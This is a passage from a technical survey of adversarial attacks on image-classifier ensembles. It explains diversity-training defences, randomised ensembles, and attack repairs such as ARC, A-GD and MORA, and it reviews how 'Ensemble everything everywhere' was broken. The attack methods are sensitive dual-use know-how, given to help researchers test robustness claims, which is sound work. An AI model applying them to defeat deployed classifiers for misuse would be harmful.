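This is the squared volume that the vectors span. It is 0 if two members divide probability among the wrong classes in the same proportions, and 1 if all the vectors are at right angles. For example, two members might both give the true class 0.70, while one gives the wrong classes 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05 and the other gives them 0.05, 0.20 and 0.05. The cosine of the angle between their vectors is 0.5, so $D = 1 - 0.5^2 = 0.75$. Training rewards a large $\log D$ and a high entropy of the averaged prediction.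 Pang and colleagues proved that the entropy term is necessary, because without it the best solution is for every member to give the true class a probability of 1 and the wrong classes a probability of 0, so the members' predictions are identical.

The members can therefore agree on the right answer while leaning towards different wrong ones. However, the measure only works if there are enough wrong classes. With two classes, there is only one wrong class, so $D$ is zero for any ensemble of two or more members.

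GAL acts on the gradients directly. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, reasoned that if two members' losses rise in the same direction, a perturbation that fools one will probably fool the other. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of member $a$'s loss with respect to the input. The method measures the alignment of each pair by cosine similarity and penalises it:

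$$\cos(g_a, g_b) = \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}, \qquad \text{GAL} = \log \sum_{a<b} \exp\big(\cos(g_a, g_b)\big)$$

The training loss is the members' average cross-entropy plus $\lambda$ times GAL. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a smooth approximation of the largest similarity among the pairs, which is harder to minimise directly. Five members form ten pairs, so GAL is 3.30 when all their gradients are parallel and 2.30 when all are at right angles to each other. Kariyappa and Qureshi also had to replace the networks' usual activation function, ReLU, because it sets many gradient entries to zero and the penalty then provides little training signal.

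DVERGE looks for the features that make each member vulnerable. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, first train all the members normally and then repeat these steps:

1. Pick a training image and an unrelated source image, for instance a dog and a ship.
2. For each member, change the ship slightly, within a perturbation bound, until one of the member's hidden layers responds as it does to the dog. The picture still looks like a ship, but that member tends to call it a dog.
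3. Train every other member to call the altered picture a ship.

Each member thus learns to resist attacks that exploit the others' weaknesses. It never trains on attacks against itself, so it can keep fragile features that the others do not share. In a test by Dbouk and Shanbhag, each of three DVERGE members withstood about 87% of the perturbations made for the others, but none of those made for itself.

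TRS adds a condition to the idea behind GAL. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, its analysis shows that low transferability requires both dissimilar gradients and smooth models. A gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of an input. If the models are not smooth, their gradients may point in different directions at the original image but in similar directions a few steps away.

These methods were meant mainly to stop attackers who rely on transfer. Kariyappa and Qureshi tested GAL only against adversarial examples made on substitute models. With five ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and a perturbation bound of 0.03, GAL raised accuracy under the most damaging of five attacks from 8.6% to 50.0%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 88.9% to 84.0%. At a bound of 0.09, accuracy under attack rose only from 3.2% to 11.7%. Yang and colleagues argued that neither ADP's measure nor GAL's matches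 the vulnerabilities that members share. They recommended adding adversarial training to DVERGE where white-box robustness matters.

In the white-box setting, what matters is how disagreement changes the average gradient. If $M$ gradients have the same length $\ell$ and every pair has cosine similarity $c$, their mean has length

$$\lVert \bar g \rVert = \ell\,\sqrt{\frac{1+(M-1)c}{M}}$$

When the gradients of an ensemble's $M$ members all have length $\ell$ and every pair has cosine similarity $c$, the length of their mean depends on $c$. If the gradients are parallel ($c = 1$), the mean also has length $\ell$. If they are at right angles ($c = 0$), its length falls to $\ell/\sqrt{M}$, which is 45% of $\ell$ for five members. At $c = -1/(M-1)$, the lowest value that all pairs can share, the mean is zero.

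PGD's step size doesn't depend on the gradient's length, so the shrinkage alone does not slow it down. But the factor by which averaging shrinks the gradient, 1/√5 for five members, is also the cosine between the mean and each member's own gradient. Moving along the mean therefore raises each member's loss only 45% as fast, per unit of distance, as moving along that member's own gradient.

Part of this slowdown is real robustness. If five linear members have equal margins and equally long gradients at right angles, fooling $k$ of them at once takes a perturbation $\sqrt{k}$ times as long, in Euclidean length, as fooling one. An attacker needs to fool three members to win a majority vote, which takes 1.73 times the length. PGD on the sum of the logits pushes against all five equally and needs 2.24 times the length. For any bound between these two values, the vote can be fooled but PGD on the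 sum finds no attack, so the ensemble wrongly appears robust. If the ensemble averages logits instead of voting, fooling it does take 2.24 times the length, and PGD's result is correct.

Gradients at right angles may not conflict when the bound applies to each pixel separately. If two members depend on entirely different pixels, their gradients are at right angles, but one perturbation can attack both members at full strength because no pixel has to move in two directions.

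Diversity training therefore makes an ensemble somewhat harder to fool, and also harder to attack using gradients. Yu and colleagues noted that an attack on the combined loss may fool most members and still leave the ensemble's prediction correct.

### Members that are already fooled

An attack also loses strength when it keeps pushing members that are already wrong. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, worked this out for linear classifiers, where the effect is easy to isolate. Let member $i$ have the margin $y(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$, with the label $y$ equal to +1 or −1, and let the ensemble average the members with weights $p_i$. As long as the ensemble is right, the attack follows

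$$\sum_i p_i w_i$$

up to sign. Nothing in this expression depends on which members the attack has already fooled. A member that is wrong by a wide margin contributes as much as one that is still right.

Perdomo and Singer replaced the combined loss with a sum of separate losses, one per member, which the attack tries to minimise. Member $i$ contributes the "reverse hinge loss" $\max\{y(w_i \cdot x + b_i),\, 0\}$. This equals the margin while the member classifies $x$ correctly and zero once it is wrong, so fooled members no longer contribute to the gradient.

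A small example shows the difference. Three members vote, the attacker may change each of two numbers $a$ and $b$ by at most 1, and the margins are

$$m_1 = 0.2 + 3a, \qquad m_2 = m_3 = 0.45 - a + b$$

Both attacks below start at $a = b = 0$ and change each number by 0.1 per step:

| Steps | Sum of margins: $a$, $b$ | $m_1$ | $m_2$, $m_3$ | Reverse hinge: $a$, $b$ | $m_1$ | $m_2$, $m_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
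| 1 | −0.1, −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.45 | −0.1, −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.45 |
| 4 | −0.4, −0.4 | −1.0 | 0.45 | 0, −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 7 | −0.7, −0.7 | −1.9 | 0.45 | −0.1, −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.05 |

The attack on the sum fools member 1 at the first step. It then keeps lowering $a$ because of member 1, which cancels all the progress that lowering $b$ makes against the other two. After four steps the sum is negative, but the vote is still right by 2 to 1, and it stays right however long the attack runs. The reverse hinge loss drops member 1 whenever that member is wrong, and after seven steps all three members are wrong.

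Perdomo and Singer proved that if the members are linear and some perturbation within the bound fools all of them, gradient descent on the reverse hinge loss gets as close as desired to the optimum. If no perturbation within the bound fools them all, they give no such guarantee, and the attack may settle on a compromise that fools fewer members than another perturbation would.

In the experiments, an attack succeeded on an image only if every classifier in the set got it wrong. Against five linear classifiers for three of the MNIST digits, the best attack on the averaged classifier failed on 55% of 100 images. The best single perturbation, which can be computed exactly for so few classifiers, failed on 30%. Against five ImageNet networks, the failure rates were 55% for an attack on the averaged logits and 36% for descent on a version of the reverse hinge loss. The ImageNet comparison is less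 clean because the first attack used a different algorithm with far fewer steps.

The effort an attack wastes on members it has already fooled does not make the members harder to fool, since an attack with a better loss fools the same members. This effort is wasted only when the attacker needs a certain number of members to be wrong, as when the ensemble votes. If the ensemble averages logits, pushing a fooled member further still lowers the combined margin.

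### Randomised ensembles

When one member answers each query at random, the attacker does not know which member will classify the perturbed input. Attackers usually respond by running PGD on the expected loss, which is the average of the members' losses weighted by their selection probabilities $\alpha_i$. With only a few members, the attacker can compute this average exactly. Dbouk and Shanbhag call this attack adaptive PGD, and they showed that against linear members it is equivalent to attacking a single classifier that may not be in the ensemble.

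Let member $i$ compute $f_i(x) = w_i \cdot x + b_i$ and predict the sign of the result. The gradient of its cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L_i = -y\,\lambda_i\,w_i, \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,y f_i(x)}}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the probability that the member gives to the wrong class. The gradient of the expected loss is therefore

$$\nabla_x \sum_i \alpha_i L_i = -y\,\bar w, \qquad \bar w = \sum_i \alpha_i \lambda_i w_i$$

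For a single linear classifier with weights $\bar w$ and any bias, the gradient of the loss is $-y\bar w$ times a positive number. That number doesn't affect PGD's step, so PGD takes the same step against this auxiliary classifier as against the ensemble. The $\lambda_i$ change as the input moves, so the auxiliary classifier changes at each step, but the two attacks follow the same path throughout.

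A perturbation can fool the auxiliary classifier without fooling any member. Suppose two equally likely members have the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), both have a bias of 0.8, the input is (0, 0) with the label +1, and the perturbation may have a Euclidean length of at most 1. The perturbation (−1, 0) lowers the first member's score to −0.2, which halves the expected accuracy. Adaptive PGD starts at the input, moves diagonally and ends at (−0.71, −0.71), where both members score about +0.09 and still classify the input correctly. It has found the point with the highest expected loss within the bound, but has not lowered the expected accuracy.

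*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), which introduced the defence that Dbouk and Shanbhag later broke, recommends averaging the members' logits rather than their losses. For linear members, this too attacks a single classifier with weights $\sum_i \alpha_i w_i$, and in the example it ends at the same point.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's alternative, ARC, deals with the members one at a time. For linear members it works as follows:

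1. Start with no perturbation and take the members in order of probability, the most likely first.
2. Compute the member's distance from its decision boundary and the shortest direction across it.
3. Add enough of that direction to the current perturbation for the member to be wrong once the result is scaled back to the bound. This is possible whenever the boundary lies within the bound.
4. Keep the new perturbation unless it raises the ensemble's expected accuracy.

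In the example, the first member alone leads ARC to (−1, 0), and the expected accuracy drops to 0.5. For neural networks, ARC approximates each member by a linear classifier around the current input, finds the nearest boundary with another class, and repeats this over many small steps.

If all the linear members are right and some perturbation within the bound lowers the expected accuracy, ARC will always find one that does, but it may not find the best one. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) points out that fooling as many linear members as possible is equivalent to fitting a linear classifier with as few errors as possible. That problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in practical time.

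Dbouk and Shanbhag tested ARC on pairs of networks trained by the 2020 defence, BAT. The first network undergoes ordinary adversarial training, and the second learns from adversarial examples made for the first. The table shows robust accuracy at a bound of 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet:

| Networks and dataset | First network alone, PGD | Randomised pair, adaptive PGD | Randomised pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
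| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

Adaptive PGD makes the pair look at least 11 points more robust than its first member, but under ARC the pair is always less robust than that member. Adding ten random restarts to adaptive PGD did not lower the ResNet-20 pair's measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which rose slightly, to 63.0%. This can happen when an attack gets better at maximising the wrong quantity.

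The gap was even larger for the three DVERGE members, each equally likely to answer, with accuracy at 43.4% under adaptive PGD and 14.9% under ARC. If each perturbation could fool only one of the three, accuracy would have stayed well above 50%. So perturbations that fool two or three members at once must be common. Perturbations made for one member rarely transfer to another, but this shows only that attacking one member rarely finds perturbations that also fool others.

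Random choice can still give real protection. For two members, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* gives the exact condition. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can fool each member, and $s$ the share on which the attacker can fool either one but no single perturbation fools both. Choosing between the members with equal probability gives an error rate under the best attack of

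$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_1 + r_2 - s)$$

This is lower than the better member's error rate exactly when $s > |r_1 - r_2|$. If the condition fails, the defender should use the better member alone.

The condition is hard to meet for BAT because its second member has no robustness of its own ($r_2 = 1$). For the ResNet-20 pair on CIFAR-10, $r_1$ is about 0.54, so $s$ would have to exceed 0.46. At least 84% of the images on which the attacker can fool the first member would then need to have no perturbation that fools both members. That is unlikely, because adversarial perturbations tend to transfer between models.

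The same work proposes BARRE, which trains each new member on attacks against the whole randomised ensemble and so keeps every member fairly robust. Five ResNet-20 networks trained this way reached 47.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the ARC attack, compared with 42.0% for one adversarially trained network. Five networks adversarially trained independently of each other reached 45.8%, so most of the gain came from choosing at random among robust members.

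## Repairing the gradient attack before giving it up

A tester can often repair a gradient attack that fails on an ensemble, and it usually makes sense to try this before a gradient-free search. One backward pass through the networks shows how each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image affects the loss, whereas one query returns only the ensemble's output for one candidate. Repairs are possible because the tester can follow the gradient of any function, even one the ensemble never computes, as long as the final input fools the real ensemble.

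The right repair depends on the fault:

| Fault | Repair | Cost of one step with $M$ members |
|---|---|---|
| The vote's gradient is zero | Attack the summed logits or a softened vote | $M$ gradients |
| One member dominates the average gradient | Average the signs of the members' gradients | $M$ gradients |
| Members already fooled still steer the attack | Attack the weakest member that is still correct | $M$ predictions and 1 gradient |
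| | Reweight the members at every step | $M$ gradients |
| The members' gradients cancel | Attack every possible majority separately | Just over $M/2$ gradients for each majority |
| Random noise changes the gradient | Average the gradient over $K$ random draws | $K$ times as many gradients |

### Replacing the vote with a smooth function

The simplest repair for a vote is to attack the sum of the members' logits:

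1. Run the current input through every member and add up the logits.
2. Take a PGD step that raises the cross-entropy loss of the sum.
3. Run the real vote on the new input, and stop if it is wrong.

The third step belongs inside the loop, because the attack can pass through an input that fools the vote and then move away from it. This repair takes little extra computation, but it fails on the three-member ensemble of the second section, whose gradients add up to zero. The repaired attack can also follow a single member with large logits.

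The alternative is to soften the vote. Yu and colleagues replaced each member's vote with

$$v^{(m)} = \operatorname{softmax}\left(z^{(m)}/\tau\right)$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature, which they set to 0.1. As $\tau$ approaches zero, each member's output approaches one full vote for its favourite class. With two classes, a member with a margin of 0.5 gives the true class 0.62 of a vote at $\tau = 1$ and 0.993 at $\tau = 0.1$.

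A lower temperature approximates the vote more closely but usually weakens the gradient. Lowering it from 1 to 0.1 reduces the weight on the gradient of a member with a margin of 0.5 from 0.24 to 0.07. For a member with a margin of 2, the weight falls from 0.10 to 0.00000002. Softening the vote amounts to multiplying every logit by $1/\tau$ and averaging the probabilities, so confident members again contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

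Sometimes the step without a useful derivative lies inside a member, as when a member rounds its input to one or two bits per pixel value. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner run the real step on the forward pass and use the derivative of a smooth approximation on the backward pass. For rounding, the approximation can be the identity function. Ravikumar and colleagues used this method to attack the members that round their inputs. Devvrit and colleagues point out that the identity function does not work for a majority vote, because the vote's output does not resemble its input, so a vote needs one of the other repairs.

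### Combining logits, probabilities or losses

An attacker who wants one gradient from several members can combine them at three places. With weights $w_m$ that add up to 1, the three losses are

$$\text{logits:}\quad J = -\log \operatorname{softmax}\Big(\sum_m w_m z^{(m)}\Big)_y$$

$$\text{probabilities:}\quad J = -\log \sum_m w_m\, p_y^{(m)}$$

$$\text{losses:}\quad J = -\sum_m w_m \log p_y^{(m)}$$

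Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, compared combining logits, probabilities and losses on four ImageNet networks. In each trial they attacked three of the networks together, using ten steps and a perturbation bound of 16/255, and then tested the resulting images on the fourth. When Inception v3 was held out, the attack succeeded against the other three on 99.7% of images when it combined logits, 95.1% when it combined probabilities and 93.8% when it combined losses. Against Inception v3, the rates were 72.1%, 62.7% and 63.1%, in the same order.

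Combining logits transferred best in every trial. It also worked best against the attacked networks, except when ResNet-152 was left out and combining probabilities reached 99.9%, compared with 99.6% for combining logits. Combining logits probably works better because the other two losses give almost no weight to members that are confident and correct, as the second section showed. It is therefore a sensible first choice even against an ensemble that averages probabilities.

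Dong and colleagues also added momentum, a running total of past gradients, each scaled to a standard size before it is added. The attack steps along the sign of this total, which helps it get past small bumps in the loss. Momentum raised the transfer rate to Inception v3 from 72.1% to 87.9% but barely changed the success rate against the attacked networks, which was already close to 100%.

Researchers are still looking for better ways to combine members' gradients, often to improve transfer. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) treats the image regions that the models attend to separately from the rest, and reports average gains of 15.0% and 9.6% over two earlier ensemble attacks on ImageNet. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) reports better transfer from an adaptive update rule, both with one model and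 with several. Both methods attack a surrogate ensemble to fool some other model, so the best method for transfer may not be the best for a white-box attack on the ensemble itself.

### Averaging signs instead of gradients

When one member's gradient is much larger than the others', averaging signs gives every member an equal say. Ravikumar and colleagues call this Average Gradient Direction, or A-GD. It moves each pixel in the direction

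$$D = \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{M} \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L_i\right)\right)$$

where $L_i$ is the loss of member $i$. This is the attack that succeeded up to 1.56 times as often as the usual one on their voting ensembles. It costs no more, because both attacks need one gradient per member.

In the third section's example, with margins $m_1 = 0.2 + 3a$ and $m_2 = m_3 = 0.45 - a + b$, the attack on the sum never fooled the vote because member 1's steep slope made it keep lowering $a$. Under A-GD, members 2 and 3 outvote member 1 on $a$, so each step raises $a$ by 0.1 and lowers $b$ by 0.1. After three steps, $m_2$ and $m_3$ are both −0.15 and the vote is wrong by 2 to 1. The attack with the reverse hinge loss needed seven steps because its goal was to fool all three members.

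Taking the sign of each member's gradient also works for confident members, whose loss gradients may be a million times smaller than the others'. Scaling a gradient down doesn't change its signs unless rounding turns its entries into exact zeros.

A stricter version, Unanimous Gradient Direction, changes a pixel only if every member's gradient has the same sign there. It weakens as the ensemble grows because the members agree on fewer pixels. If the signs were independent coin tosses, three members would agree on a quarter of the pixels and five on a sixteenth.

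A-GD has two limits. It ignores the size of each gradient, which is right for an ensemble that votes but can be wrong for one that averages logits, where a large effect on one member can outweigh small effects on two others. It also doesn't help when gradients truly conflict. In the three-member example in the second section, the signs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), which add up to zero just as the gradients do.

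### Attacking the weakest member, or every majority

Devvrit and colleagues get around conflicting gradients by following only one at a time:

1. Run the vote on the current input, and stop if it is wrong.
2. Among the members that still classify the input correctly, find the one that gives the true class the lowest probability.
3. Take one step of a gradient attack against that member alone, and go back to the first step.

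Any attack that works in small steps will do for the third step, including PGD and the stronger gradient attacks in AutoAttack. On the three-member example, with the margins $m_1 = 0.5 + a$, $m_2 = 0.5 + b$ and $m_3 = 0.5 - a - b$, this method finds the adversarial example that the sum cannot reveal. All three margins start at 0.5, so the first choice is a tie, which goes here to member 1. Each step changes a number by 0.1:

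| Steps | $a$ and $b$ | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | right, 3 to 0 |
| 1 | −0.1 and 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | right, 3 to 0 |
| 6 | −0.6 and 0 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | right, 2 to 1 |
| 7 | −0.6 and −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 1.2 | right, 2 to 1 |
| 12 | −0.6 and −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1.7 | wrong, 2 to 1 |

After the first step, member 1 is the weakest, so the attack keeps targeting it until it misclassifies the input. Member 2 is then the weakest member still classifying correctly, and the attack fools it in six more steps.

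However, the method is greedy, and the weakest member may be the wrong one to attack. Starting from $a = b = 0.1$, the attack fools member 3, which has the smallest margin, in two steps. But no input within the bound fools both member 3 and another member. Fooling members 1 and 3, for example, requires $a$ below −0.5 and $a + b$ above 0.5, so $b$ would have to exceed 1. The attack then alternates between member 3 and one of the others and never succeeds. It does succeed in ten steps from $a = b = -0.1$, so this attack needs several random starting points.

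A more thorough method is to attack every group of members large enough to decide the vote. For each group, the attacker adds the members' margins and runs PGD on the sum, ignoring the other members. The example has three such groups, all pairs. The margins of members 1 and 2 add up to $1 + a + b$, so PGD lowers $a$ and $b$ together and flips the vote in six steps. The other two sums are $1 - b$ and $1 - a$, and attacking either fools only member 3.

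The number of groups grows quickly with ensemble size, from 3 for three members to 10 for five, 35 for seven and 126 for nine. Devvrit and colleagues used the method only on ensembles of three. On those, the weakest-member attack combined with AutoAttack's gradient methods was stronger.

With more than two classes, fooling a majority of members may not be enough, because the fooled members can predict different wrong classes. If three members predict three different classes, no class has a majority, and the ensembles of Devvrit and colleagues pick one of the three at random. An attacker can avoid such ties by pushing the chosen members towards the same wrong class.

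### Shifting weight to the members not yet fooled

Other attacks follow all the members at once but change their weights at every step. Bui, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization*, treat each member's loss as a separate objective. They started from a standard method that chooses non-negative weights $w_i$, adding up to 1, so as to make the combined gradient as short as possible:

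$$\min_w \Big\lVert \sum_i w_i \nabla_x L_i \Big\rVert^2$$

A small step along the resulting direction raises every member's loss, if any direction does. But the method tends to give most weight to the members with the shortest gradients. When the gradients are at right angles, each member's weight is inversely proportional to the square of its gradient's length. In an ensemble of four different networks, an EfficientNet had an average gradient length of 0.98, while the others averaged between 4.3 and 7.4. The EfficientNet received 53% of the weight on average, and the attack did worse than one with equal weights.

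Bui and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the quantity being minimised. If $u$ members still classify the input correctly, the penalty is a constant times

$$\Omega(w) = \sum_{i\ \text{fooled}} w_i^2 + \frac{1}{u}\Big(1 - \sum_{i\ \text{not fooled}} w_i\Big)^2$$

The penalty is zero when all the weight is on members that are still correct. Unlike the reverse hinge loss, it lets a fooled member keep a little weight, so the attack does not undo its own progress.

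The attack, called TA-MOO, fooled all four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at once on 38.0% of the test images, using a bound of 8/255, 100 steps and the cross-entropy loss. Equal weights achieved 28.2%, and TA-MOO without the penalty achieved 25.2%. The average success rate against a single member rose much less, from 48.3% with equal weights to 51.1% with TA-MOO. Most of the gain therefore came from fooling the members on the same images, which is the goal of an ensemble attack.

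An attacker who needs only a majority vote doesn't have to fool every member and can ignore the hardest ones. A rival method that concentrates on the hardest member to fool, the one with the lowest loss, reached 35.8% in the same test. In the three-member example, TA-MOO has no direction to follow from an input that all three members classify correctly, because no change raises all three losses at once.

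### MORA's weights and loss

MORA, the attack of Yu and colleagues, adapts its weights to the ensemble's aggregation rule. Let $k_m$ be the margin of member $m$ in logits. Let $p$ and $q$ be the softened probabilities, at temperature $\tau$, that the member gives to the true class and to the strongest wrong class. The weight of the member is

$$\beta_m = \mathbb{1}[k_m > 0]\;\frac{q\,(1 + p - q)}{\tau M}$$

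$\tau$ is 0.1 for a vote and 1 for averaged probabilities. For averaged logits the fraction drops out, and the weight is 1 for a member that is still correct and 0 for one that is wrong.

The fraction is the weight from the second section, adjusted for the temperature, so it still favours members close to their decision boundary. The attack works better because of the other parts of the design. The factor $\mathbb{1}[k_m > 0]$ removes a member as soon as it is wrong, and the loss restores the scale of whatever is left:

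$$L = \text{CE}\Big(\lambda\, N\Big(\sum_m \beta_m z^{(m)}\Big) + (1-\lambda)\, N\big(z^{(E)}\big),\; y\Big)$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy computed from logits, $z^{(E)}$ is the ensemble's combined output, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, balances the reweighted members against the whole ensemble. The function $N$ divides a vector of scores by its margin, or returns zeros if the margin is not positive. The attack treats the weights $\beta_m$ and the divisors as constants when it computes the gradient.

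In the earlier example, an ensemble averages the probabilities of three members with margins of 1, 20 and 20, and PGD keeps pushing the first member after fooling it. MORA instead sets that member's weight to zero once it is wrong. The other two have weights of about 0.0000000014, but MORA divides by the margin of the weighted sum, which cancels this factor and gives the attack a usable gradient against both. MORA therefore resembles a gradual version of the weakest-member attack.

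The division cannot restore a weight that has been rounded to exactly zero. At a temperature of 0.1, single-precision arithmetic rounds the weight to zero once a member's margin passes about 10, so very confident members need a higher temperature.

MORA also starts with very large steps. At step $i$ out of $I$, counting from zero, the step size is

$$\alpha_i = \epsilon\left(1 + \cos(\pi i / I)\right)$$

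which falls from $2\epsilon$ almost to zero. The first steps can carry a pixel across its whole allowed range. That helps in the three-member example from $a = b = 0.1$, where the weakest-member attack gets stuck. Leaving out MORA's momentum, the first step raises both numbers to 1 and fools member 3. Members 1 and 2 are now the only ones with any weight, so the second step lowers both numbers to about −1, where the vote is wrong.

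### What MORA found

Yu and colleagues tested MORA on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 0.01, using small ResNet-20 networks as members. PGD had 500 steps per image, AutoAttack up to about 4,900, and the strongest version of MORA up to 1,400. That version runs 100 steps at each of five values of $\lambda$, then 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes. These are the robust accuracies for ensembles of eight members:

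| Training method and rule | PGD | AutoAttack | MORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAL, vote | 49.56% | 31.39% | 20.16% |
| GAL, averaged probabilities | 53.39% | 37.46% | 27.44% |
| GAL, averaged logits | 53.67% | 30.89% | 30.66% |
| DVERGE, vote | 53.72% | 50.04% | 46.10% |
| DVERGE, averaged probabilities | 59.13% | 56.71% | 55.57% |
| DVERGE, averaged logits | 60.95% | 60.52% | 60.49% |

PGD overestimated the robustness of the voting GAL ensemble by 29 points. The vote has no gradient, and the ensemble's members were trained to have conflicting gradients. The DVERGE ensemble with averaged logits seems to have neither problem to any serious degree, and PGD overestimated its robustness by less than half a point. Repairing the attack lowers robust accuracy only if the gradient was faulty, so close agreement between plain PGD and a repaired attack is some evidence that the gradient is sound.

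When GAL averages its members' logits, gradient attacks have trouble only because of the members themselves. PGD overestimated robust accuracy by 23 points, but AutoAttack came within 0.3 points of MORA, so a better general-purpose gradient attack was enough and knowledge of the ensemble added almost nothing. When the members voted instead, AutoAttack's estimate was still 11 points too high.

How the members are trained also matters. When Yu and colleagues used DVERGE members with adversarial training and a perturbation bound of 0.03, PGD overestimated robust accuracy by at most about two points for either way of averaging. For voting, it overestimated by 17 points with three members, 8 with five and 3 with eight.

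Reweighting seems to account for much of MORA's advantage. On three ensembles that average probabilities, MORA needed 7, 10 and 31 steps to do better than PGD or any of AutoAttack's gradient losses did in 500. A version without reweighting was faster at first but made little progress after about ten steps, perhaps because it kept attacking the easy members after fooling them.

### Averaging over randomness

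Some ensembles add random noise to the input or change it at random, so the gradient differs every time the attacker computes it. The standard repair, called expectation over transformation, is to average over $K$ random draws $r_1, \dots, r_K$ at the same input:

$$g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \nabla_x L(x, y; r_j)$$

The random error in the average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so 100 draws reduce it to a tenth. If the ensemble picks one of a few members at random, even the exact average can be a poor guide (see the third section), and an attack such as ARC does better.

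### The case of "Ensemble everything everywhere"

The gradient attack needed several repairs at once against "Ensemble everything everywhere", a well-known defence that Fort and Lakshminarayanan designed to resist attacks without adversarial training. The defence makes four versions of a CIFAR image, measuring 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels on each side. It adds random noise to each version, shifts it a little and slightly changes its contrast and colour. A single network takes all four versions together, and CrossMax combines the predictions from its layers.

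They reported a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack with a bound of 8/255. The CIFAR-10 result was comparable to the three best models on a public leaderboard, and the CIFAR-100 result was about five points better than the best. There was also reason to think the gradients were sound. When an attack changed an image without limit to make the model assign it to a particular class, the result looked like that class to a person, which is typical of robust models.

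Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with the published code. Their CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 61.8% under AutoAttack, lower than the paper's figure because the paper used larger models that were not public. They first tested the original attack on a model whose last layer they had retrained so that every input had an adversarial example nearby. The attack succeeded on only 60% of the inputs, so its failures on the real defence were weak evidence of robustness.

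Their own attack combined the repairs as follows:

1. Replace CrossMax with the plain mean of the layers' logits, and run PGD on this altered model.
2. At each step, average the gradient over many draws of the random noise.
3. Replace the cross-entropy with a loss based on the margin, and use more steps and up to 100 draws.
4. Test the result on the original defence, with CrossMax and the noise in place.

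The table shows how robust accuracy fell as they added each part:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD on the defence itself, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the plain mean, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with the new loss, more steps and more draws | 11.3% | 13.8% |

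Replacing CrossMax with a plain mean caused the largest single drop in robust accuracy, 21 points on CIFAR-10, but that change alone left robust accuracy at 33%. Lowering it to 11% also required the other repairs.

A second attack used AutoAttack's version of PGD, also on the plain mean and averaged over the noise. It allowed three times the perturbation bound for the first 30% of its steps and twice the bound for the next 30%, because larger bounds make promising directions easier to find, then returned to the real bound. It lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 13.8%. Counting an image as robust only if both attacks failed gave 10.9%. These results come from 100 images and vary by two or three points between runs, so the ranking of the last few attacks means little, but the fall from 62% to 11% is far larger than that variation.

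*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) replied to an earlier version of this evaluation, in which a programming error let the attack exceed the perturbation bound. The figures above are from the corrected version. Fort also ran an adaptive attack within the bound on a stronger model that combined predictions from 54 layers, and measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy was 13.6% in the corrected evaluation, with both attacks together. The models differed, but both results are far below the 48% first reported.

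Fort also questions what counts as a successful attack. At a lecture, the audience saw two attacked images, one of a house and one of a sea, and chose from a short list of classes. Most chose the model's labels, "road" for the house and "mountain" for the sea. If a perturbation of 8/255 can change what people see, some of the model's "errors" may be reasonable answers. But two images and a short list of choices are weak evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations had a recognisable meaning. No revised version of the defence seems to have followed.

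Boytsov et al. (2025), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, deliberately produced an even larger gap, mainly to expose weaknesses in AutoAttack. They put a small differentiable network in front of adversarially trained classifiers and combined several such models into a randomised ensemble. On CIFAR-10, with a bound of 8/255, the ensemble's accuracy was 90.8% under the full AutoAttack and 18.2% under an adaptive attack.

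## Choosing a search that needs no gradient

A tester needs a gradient-free search when the weights are inaccessible, as with most commercial interfaces. They also need one when the ensemble's members have no gradient, as with decision trees, whose outputs change only in jumps. Voting among neural networks does not by itself require such a search, because the attacks in the previous section can use the members' logits. Even with full access, a search is worth running if the gradient may be misleading, for instance when PGD fails at a bound large enough that it should succeed. The tester should then run both the search and the repaired gradient attack, since each has outperformed the other in published tests.

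The term "gradient-free" covers two kinds of method. Some estimate the gradient from queries and follow it, so they have many of the same problems as PGD. Others only compare candidates' scores, without estimating a gradient.

### Estimating a gradient from queries

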